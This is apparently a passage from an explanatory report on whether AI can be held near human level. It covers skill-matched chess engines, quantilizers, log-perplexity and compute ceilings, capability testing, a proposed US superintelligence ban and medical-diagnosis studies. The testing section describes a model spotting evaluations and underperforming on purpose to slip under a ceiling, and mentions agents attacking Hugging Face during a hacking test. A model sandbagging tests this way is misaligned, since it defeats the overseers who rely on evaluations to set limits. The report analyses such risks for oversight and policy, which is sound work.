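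They want systems to learn from the results of their own actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Progress in this kind of training doesn't slow down just because a system has reached human level, since the proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it. The speed of feedback matters more. A computer can check a proof in moments, while a drug trial takes years, a delay that Silver and Sutton see as a natural brake on progress. Systems that learn from results are therefore likely to surpass people in mathematics long before they surpass them in choosing treatments, which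 would make their already uneven capabilities more uneven.

Supporters of a ceiling might turn Silver and Sutton's argument around and say that if human data and human judgement hold a system near human level, developers could keep it there by using nothing else. This might work roughly for problems that no person has solved. But OpenAI's chief scientist linked his models' jump in mathematics to better prediction of text, which doesn't fit well with the claim that gains from human data are running out. OpenAI's models also learn by trial and error after pretraining, so the jump doesn't show how far imitation alone can go.

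Such a ban would also make AI systems less useful, because current systems owe much of their usefulness to checking their work against reality. A programming assistant that had never run any code would write worse code at every skill level, including levels well below the best human programmer's.

### Matching a chess player

People who play chess for fun rarely want an opponent that always wins, so researchers have tried to build programs that play at a chosen human level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine models that predict the moves people of a given strength would make. Each model learned from Lichess players in a different rating band, from the 1,100s to the 1,900s.

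Allie, a later system, uses one model for every level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games, with roughly equal numbers from each band of ratings. They put both players' ratings at the start of each game's record, so that the model learned how play varies with strength. A rating enters the model as a blend of two signals, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one. The weak signal's share is

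(3,000 − rating) / 2,500,

which makes it 60% for a player rated 1,500.

Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. The best version explores more possible continuations the longer it predicts a person would think, and hardly any when it predicts an immediate reply.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the people into 200-point rating bands and compared each program's performance with its opponents' average rating. A perfectly matched program's performance would equal that average in every band.

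| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against players rated about 1,100 | Strength against players rated about 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the closest of its nine models | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie without looking ahead | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie looking ahead equally on every move | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie looking ahead where people would pause | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

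An average gap of 49 points is small. The stronger side would expect to score about 57%, compared with 70% for a gap of 146. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia because it was trained on players rated no higher than the 1,900s, while some opponents were rated 2,600.

Training a program on the games of people at a certain level can make it stronger or weaker than they are. Against weak players, every program was too strong, perhaps partly because imitation removes some of people's blunders. Against the strongest, the programs that didn't look ahead were more than 350 points too weak, even though Allie had been trained on games by players at that level. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and copying their moves doesn't fully reproduce this. The developers needed a further method and thousands of test games to correct these errors.

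Allie also resembles people in ways the ratings don't capture. Its predicted move matched the human one about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for Maia, and it usually resigned when a person would have. One opponent liked that it made human mistakes, unlike weakened versions of Stockfish, whose mistakes struck him as absurd. Human-like mistakes also make a system easier to supervise, because someone who works with it can guard against familiar errors much more easily than strange ones. However, the players knew they were facing a program, and several complained that it blundered late in games.

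Allie's success as an opponent doesn't show that weaker players would do better with a matched partner. A player who only copies her partner's moves would do best with the strongest program available. A matched partner might help more if the two took turns, because a brilliant move can lead to a position that a weaker player can't handle. She might also learn more from a matched partner. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues hope that skill matching will help people work with and oversee superhuman systems, but their trial didn't test that.

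Allie also isn't limited to the level at which it plays, since its operator can make the same model imitate a beginner or a grandmaster by changing one number. A program like Allie can be very good at matching a chosen level, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to exceed that level. Leahy expected a similar weakness in Conjecture's human-level design.

### Why a profession is harder

A chess rating is a single number that predicts who will win, but no such number exists for doctors. One doctor may be excellent at diagnosis and bad at explaining it, and another may be the reverse. A developer who wants a system to match "a good doctor" has to choose a level for each part of the job, and training that improves one part may push another past its target.

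Chess players also leave millions of complete records, each with the players' ratings and the result. Medical records rarely show how good the doctor was, and they leave out much of what she noticed and considered, so a model can't learn to predict it. Difficult professional decisions are more like slow chess games, and Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had less data on those because most people play fast games online.

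Testing is harder too. Ignoring draws, about 200 games are enough to estimate a player's score to within seven percentage points. If a doctor misses a serious illness in one consultation out of 1,000, a researcher would need roughly 15,000 consultations to estimate that rate to within half its value, and would have to know the right diagnosis in each. The test could also harm patients who receive a system's mistaken advice, whereas a lost game harms no one.

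Developers could avoid some of these problems by aiming for a range instead of an exact level. Reading chest scans at a level between that of a competent radiologist and an excellent one is a realistic target, because many scans have known outcomes. Hardware limits and data filtering can also lower a system's abilities, but developers can't use them to predict where in that range it will end up. For a whole profession, "about human level" currently describes test results more than something developers can set in advance.

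### Choosing among actions people might take

Another approach limits how hard a system searches for the best action, instead of how capable it is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents this idea from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. She starts from the danger of a system that always picks the highest-scoring action. If its makers tell it to make money on the stock market, it may choose a strategy that crashes the market, because the score doesn't penalize a crash.

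Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a trusted set of actions, such as everything that competent doctors might do for a particular patient, weighted by how often they would do it. The system ranks these actions by how well it predicts they will work, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the set, such as the top 1% when *q* = 0.01.

This limits how much harm the system can do. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted set and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The average harm from the trusted set is

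*H* = Σ *p*(*a*) *h*(*a*), added up over all actions.

The quantilizer picks an action from the top fraction with probability *p*(*a*)/*q* and never picks any other. Its average harm is therefore

Σ *p*(*a*) *h*(*a*) / *q*, added up over the top actions only.

That sum can't exceed *H*/*q*, because it leaves out some actions and adds none.

Suppose one trusted action in a million is disastrous. In a typical million actions, the top 1% contains 10,000. At worst, the disastrous one is among them, and the quantilizer has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. A system that always picked the top action would choose the disastrous one whenever it ranked first.

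A smaller *q* makes the system more effective and more dangerous. The next table gives the expected quality of trusted actions in standard deviations above the average, assuming that this quality follows a bell curve.

| *q* | Average quality of the action chosen | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
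| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in *q* allows ten times as much risk and brings a smaller improvement than the last. An operator who can estimate both could choose a sensible compromise, which most methods of limiting AI don't allow. But *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes them as still theoretical.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted set. To be 95% confident that no more than one action in a million is disastrous, someone would have to watch about three million actions without seeing a disaster. In practice, the system would probably learn the set by imitating people, and its imitation would contain errors. Suppose one action in 10,000 in the learned set is something no doctor would do, and these actions all score in the top 1%. They would make up 1% of that top 1%, so the system would choose one of them about once in every 100 decisions,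 far more often than the guarantee allows.

The bound also covers only one choice at a time. A system that makes 10,000 choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Plans with several steps are worse. If the system picks from the top 1% at each step, a sequence of three steps can become up to 100³, or a million, times as likely as it was in the trusted set. Something people would do once in a million attempts could then become certain. A developer can avoid this by having the system choose among whole plans, but a trusted set of plans is much harder to collect than a trusted set of single actions.

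The harm an action does can also depend on how many copies of a system take it. One trader who sells a share does no damage, but 100,000 copies that all sell at once might cause the crash Taylor wanted to prevent. The calculation treats the harm from each action as fixed, so it leaves out this effect unless the trusted set describes what the copies would do together.

A quantilizer also can't choose an action outside its trusted set, and it rarely chooses one that is extremely unusual within that set. If only one researcher in a billion would think of the experiment that leads to a cure, the system will almost never try it unless *q* is close to one in a billion, which is small enough to make the bound useless. Quantilizers therefore suit people who want AI to do what a very good professional would do on a good day, but not those who want it to solve problems that professionals can't.

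## Whether a ceiling can be measured and enforced

A speed limit works because drivers have speedometers and the police have radar guns. A ceiling on AI capability likewise needs a scale developers can use to know when to stop, and a way for other people to check that they did.

Test scores rank models but don't show how far apart they are. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly and another answers 80%. The second is probably better at questions of that kind. On a harder test, the same two models might score 5% and 40%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 35, though neither model has changed.

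A regulator only needs to rank models by capability to enforce a fixed ceiling, because it can name one model and forbid anything more capable. Raising the ceiling in small steps also requires measuring how far apart models are in capability, since nobody can tell a small step from a large one on a scale with uneven units. Combining many tests into one index doesn't fully solve this, because whoever builds the index has to assume how scores rise with ability, and a different assumption would space the models differently.

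### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by log-perplexity and agree on limits partly in those terms. To measure it, a developer takes text the model has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*.

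Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The sum of the logarithms is −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 1.15. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score zero.

The Free Press Journal reports the values Pachocki published. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability a model gives the right token, assuming the values use natural logarithms.

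| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | More new abilities, not yet known |

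These small differences add up over a long text. A model at 0.70 gives a typical 100-token passage about 400 times the probability that a model at 0.76 does.

Log-perplexity has two advantages as a ceiling. Developers can measure it during pretraining and stop when it reaches an agreed value. It may also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.7 and may not be testing for them.

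The same ignorance makes it hard to choose the limit. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's blunter remark that nobody on Earth predicted it. Developers held to a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know which dangers they had avoided.

Log-perplexity also doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A ceiling just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

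Companies can't easily compare their scores either, because they use different text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same page the same probability, *e*⁻²⁰⁰, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first scores 0.8 and the second scores 1.0, although they predict the page equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need to use the same text.

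The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI took its figures from a fixed sample of its own code, and that other laboratories' figures aren't available. OpenAI can't publish the sample without the risk that rivals' models might learn it. The sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

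A model with lower perplexity doesn't always give more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to get the lower perplexity. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time but is always 99.9% sure. Its log-perplexity is 0.69. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% sure has a lower log-perplexity, 0.50, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

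Nobody knows the lowest possible score. According to Mint, Pachocki expects it to be above zero because some of the text is unpredictable, and he says that small gains near that floor will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30. Equal reductions in log-perplexity may therefore correspond to very different gains in ability.

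Log-perplexity has no human level. A good programmer knows what a program should do, but she doesn't normally assign a probability to each next piece of a colleague's code. Even if she did, her score would be a poor measure of her programming ability, if Yudkowsky's argument about prediction is right. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and they can't determine human level from log-perplexity alone.

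Companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible, but a company close to a capability ceiling would want its model to look worse. It could lower the model's score by testing it on unfamiliar text, so an outside inspector would need to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test.

Pachocki has set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He suggests that developers might first need a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

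### Limits on computing power

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, because this depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An inspector can count the chips without needing to understand intelligence.

Aguirre proposes a hard cap on the computing power used to train AI, to keep systems from becoming too capable, and another on the computing power used to run it, to keep them from working too quickly. The second cap matters because no one can tell from training compute how many copies a company will run or how long each will think about a question. Aguirre would enforce both caps by law and through security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips.

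But a fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If developers become *g* times as efficient each year, the same number of operations after *t* years does as much as

*gᵗ*

times that number did at the start. Cunningham and colleagues put past improvement at about three times a year. Suppose a law limits training to 10²⁵ operations, and a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 2,900 chips to reach the limit in 100 days. The next table shows how the cap would erode if efficiency improved three or six times a year, and how few chips a developer would eventually need to match the original run.

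| Years later | Effective compute under the cap, at 3 times a year | Chips to match the original run | Effective compute under the cap, at 6 times a year | Chips to match the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 960 | 6 times | 480 |
| 2 | 9 times | 320 | 36 times | 80 |
| 3 | 27 times | 110 | 216 times | 13 |

The faster rate is only an illustration, but Pachocki expects that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. However, some methods may help mainly on large machines, so a cap might lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests.

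A regulator could lower the cap every year to keep effective compute constant. After three years at the slower rate, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. The rule would then cover anyone with about 110 chips, including many universities and small companies. At the faster rate, it would cover anyone with 13. Compute caps therefore seem most useful for gaining a few years. A permanent ceiling would eventually require inspectors to look for very small groups of chips.

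Efficiency gains are one reason to combine compute with another measure. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, isn't sure log-perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Better pretraining methods lower a model's log-perplexity even if the amount of compute stays the same.

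### Tests of particular abilities

Regulators could also test for the abilities they are worried about, such as breaking into a bank or helping someone make a virus. Unlike log-perplexity, these tests can pick up gains from reasoning, tools and later stages of training. Researchers can give the same tasks to people, so a rule could forbid a system that outperforms the median security expert. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests to log-perplexity, but it hasn't proposed a specific test as the industry's common measure.

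Even a good test covers only part of a job. The Persuasion article opposing a treaty points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a model that passes the exam may still be unable to practise law. The article also argues that intelligence, like beauty, is a subjective judgement and can't be calculated. That is a good argument against a single limit on "intelligence", but it doesn't rule out a limit on the ability to break into banks, because a test can show whether a system gets in.

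Tests can prove that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model can find a way into a well-defended network once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who run 100 attempts have a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. If the model is then run a million times, about 1,000 attempts should succeed.

Tests are even less reliable if the model notices them and holds back. Suppose a model can do 70% of a set of hacking tasks, but recognises 80% of the tasks as tests and fails those on purpose. It would score 14%, well below a ceiling of 50%. If testers made the tasks realistic enough that it recognised only 20% of them, it would score 56%, and they would see that it was over the ceiling. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested or trained, and expects current methods of checking their alignment to get worse, according to The Free Press Journal.

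One way testers can respond is to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. But outsiders need deep access to the model to do this, and a company near the ceiling has a reason to refuse. Testing also has to wait until a capable model exists, and it can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

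Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to letting a company proceed just because its model did badly on dangerous tasks, but a much weaker one to stopping a company whose model did well on them, since success on those tasks is hard to dismiss.

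| Measure | When developers know the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods, and extra thinking when the model runs |
| Log-perplexity | During pretraining | Gains from later training, reasoning and tools |
| Tests of abilities | Once they have a model to test | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the model hides |

The three measures work fairly well together because they are available at different times. A regulator could use compute to decide which training runs to watch, log-perplexity to decide when a run should stop for review, and tests to decide whether anyone may use the model. None of them would fix the ceiling at human level, but together they could keep new models close to models people had already examined.

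### What the proposed bans would forbid

Most proposals for a legal ban start from the word "superintelligence" rather than from a measurement. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes these conditions and names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among those who called for the prohibition.

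These conditions take the decision away from the companies that would profit from approval. They don't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show public support. That vagueness is acceptable in a public appeal, but an official deciding whether to lift a ban would need a procedure.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and they changed its definition of superintelligence within three weeks. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition would have banned human-level AI too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced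 the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the early definition would probably have banned a product already on sale.

The two lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 September with a narrower definition. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". AI that only matched people would now be legal under this part of the definition. But a second part covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its general level of ability.

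Under the new wording, a court must still decide which humans to compare the AI with. "Most" also depends on how someone divides up the domains. Suppose a system is better than people at mathematics and programming but worse at memory, vision and hearing. It exceeds them in two domains out of five. If a prosecutor divides mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, the same system exceeds them in five out of eight and becomes illegal.

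The second part of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. The bill therefore also relies on warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. The deception criterion is far too broad as it stands, because any chatbot that can play a bluffing game can deceive people to some extent, as can every competent human negotiator. Regulators would have to set a level for each ability, which brings back the problems with testing.

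The bill's clearest number, a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, is in a different section. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that work on systems at or above this threshold would pause immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The precise threshold therefore applies only to the temporary pause, and the boundary of the permanent ban is vague. If the department kept the figure of 10²⁵, better training methods would allow more capable systems to be built below it each year.

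The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, for companies, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company. These would give companies a reason to stay well below the ceiling, but they would also make a court reluctant to convict anyone when the case depends on the meaning of "most domains". A charge of exceeding 10²⁵ operations would be much easier to prove.

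The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. President Trump could also veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he promises to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

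### Protective uses

Persuasion objects that a ban could block the design of vaccines. The bill's ban on superintelligence wouldn't, because a program can design vaccines without exceeding people in most domains, but the objection applies more to some other parts of the bill. Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and says the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

The ban on helping to design biological weapons is more of a problem. A system that predicts how mutations help a virus escape the immune system is useful both for designing a vaccine that will still work next year and for making a virus that vaccines can't stop. Tests of ability can't separate the two uses, because both rely on the same ability.

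A regulator could instead control who uses the system. It might license secure laboratories to use it, much as only some laboratories may keep dangerous viruses. This would preserve most of the system's protective value if a few hundred laboratories do most of the work on vaccines. It would preserve less in computer security, where millions of organisations have software to defend. A hospital's IT staff might need a flaw-finding AI as urgently as a government agency does.

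The objection is strongest if attackers can still use AI above the ceiling, so the harm to defenders depends on how well the authorities can enforce the ceiling against everyone else.

### Why a developer or a country might cheat

A company that secretly passed a ceiling could gain a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is worth $1 trillion, that breaking the rule would add $500 billion, and that the state would dissolve it if it got caught. If *d* is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

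(1 − *d*) × 500 > *d* × 1,000,

which is true whenever *d* is below one in three. Even a very harsh penalty works only if inspectors have a good chance of finding out. Prison terms would help, because executives can't pass those on to shareholders.

Companies can also weaken a rule before it becomes law. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock likes many of Amodei's proposals but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. The company could disprove this prediction by backing a bill that contains those proposals.

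No court can dissolve China or the United States. Each country's choice depends on what it thinks it would get by building superintelligence alone. The next table shows one country's payoffs, again with invented numbers.

| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | *W* | 1 |

If *W* is 4, building is better whatever the other country does. This is roughly Trump's view, since he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If *W* is 2, perhaps because a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, holding back is better if the other country is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Sanders's picture of a race towards a cliff implies an even lower *W*.

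Much of the argument about China therefore depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If the winner of a race to build one could control it, a treaty would need penalties big enough to outweigh the benefit of winning. If not, both countries would mainly need confidence that the other was complying, which good inspections could provide.

The bill's sponsors don't want America to hold back alone forever, so the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop others from building it. But Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged opposition, including from the industry, to a mandatory pause at home before any international deal. That objection is reasonable against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause, because Trump says America leads China "by a lot", and a country a year ahead can stop for six months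 without losing its lead.

Others want an agreement with China that both sides can check. Representative Ro Khanna has called for basic inspections, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that didn't endorse the bill, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. A government would struggle at first to hide the largest training runs from inspectors, because they need huge buildings, a lot of power and chips from very few suppliers.

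Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a company could say it was doing one while doing the other. Chips could keep a tamper-resistant record of their work, along the lines Aguirre suggests, but both countries would have to trust the chips. To measure log-perplexity or test for dangerous abilities, inspectors would need access to the models, which contain commercial and military secrets.

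The sponsors compare their penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and Aguirre also sees nuclear agreements as a precedent. But nuclear inspectors have a great advantage, because even a modern bomb takes kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips every year. Inspections that looked only for big data centres might work well for two or three years and then miss important training runs, unless the countries used that time to agree on access to the models as well.

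## How good an AI doctor should be

Limiting AI to human level in every ability would limit its skill at diagnosis as well as hacking. That limit is hard to defend if patients die of mistakes that a better doctor would have avoided. But a hospital also has to check an AI's work and answer for its mistakes, and both may be easier if the AI is about as good as a competent doctor. Researchers have compared AI with doctors often enough to provide some data on this choice.

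### Difficult cases on paper

In many tests of medical AI, the system gets a tidy account of a patient and has to give a diagnosis. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, objects in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". His colleagues wanted a test in which the doctor or the AI has to find out what is wrong.

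*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into such a test. The player starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers only what the player asks, and invents a plausible result if the file doesn't contain one. Another model marks the diagnosis, and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

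Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one general language model play five doctors. They rank the possible diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, look for cheaper tests and check for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

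| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on a budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors solved about 20% of the cases on average, and the best of them solved 41%. Suleyman's essay mistakenly gives the average as the most they managed. The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, and all were generalists, who would normally send patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also didn't let them look anything up, because they might have found the published cases.

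A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and this time some doctors could use textbooks and the internet. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026) reports that doctors solved 36% of the cases with these references and 22% without them. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2%. The ban on references therefore explains part of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but much less than half.

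Microsoft's researchers also added 325 cases from an American database of emergency patients. MAI-DxO solved 80.3% of them and the doctors 46.8%. These cases are closer to ordinary hospital work, but their recorded diagnoses are less reliable. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians reviewed 71 of the database's cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases contain errors at the same rate, an AI could lose marks for a correct diagnosis or gain them for repeating a doctor's mistake.

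Much of MAI-DxO's success comes from the general models inside it. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the journal cases. Microsoft's five-doctor arrangement added about four points and lowered the cost, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. It helped weaker models more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

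The biggest omission in the 2025 study is that it included no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who had none. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and five have a serious illness. A system that catches all five but raises a false alarm for 10% of the others would send about 100 people for scans they didn't need.

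Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. VirasoroVirtual's *La IA de Microsoft acertó el 83% de casos médicos complejos* (2026) reports that Microsoft now defines "medical superintelligence" as surpassing the best human health systems in reasoning and coordination throughout a patient's care. That is a much higher standard than the expert-level diagnosis Suleyman described a year earlier. Beating generalists who work alone is weak evidence that a system is close to meeting the new standard.

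### Patients in a clinic

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, has gone further into ordinary practice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient had an urgent appointment for a single complaint and typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript. AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini models, with no extra medical training.

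A physician watched every chat by video and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress. No physician had to stop a chat, which is reassuring, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3%. The physicians did step in with comments. Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions, including one when AMIE referred to a past operation as upcoming, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) counts as many as six chats that physicians corrected or added to.

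Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians used medical records to work out a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had attended.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| First | 56% |
| Among the first three | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 90% |

For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Many of these diagnoses were a doctor's conclusion, often reached after seeing AMIE's list, so AMIE may have influenced the answers that the researchers later used to mark it. However, its accuracy stayed high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

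Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The doctors had more information, because they had met the patients and had AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

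The trial also had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. It left out people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't have English as their main language or had only a phone. Two other patients had to drop out when the chat revealed they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or their mental health instead of the complaint on their chart. Working doctors see such patients all the time and can't exclude them.

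AI's abilities look uneven within medicine too. AI is far better than the average generalist at written puzzles, about as good at ordinary diagnosis, and somewhat worse at making a plan that a patient can follow and afford. Microsoft now plans its own trial with the same Boston hospital. According to UA.News, patients will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors' decisions.

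### When doctors use the AI

Most hospitals that adopt an AI doctor will want a human doctor to use it, at least at first. The evidence is mixed on whether a doctor with a good AI does better than either alone.

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors descriptions of complex cases to diagnose. Half the doctors could use ChatGPT Plus, and the others used ordinary references and Google. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* reports a median accuracy of 76.3% with ChatGPT and 73.7% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors with ChatGPT were slightly faster, at 519 seconds a case instead of 565. ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%, much better than the doctors who used it.

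The researchers suggest that their own carefully written instructions helped ChatGPT when it worked alone. Doctors might do better with training, or with instructions prepared by a hospital. The researchers also expect ChatGPT to do worse with real patients, because the case descriptions already contained the history, examination and test results.

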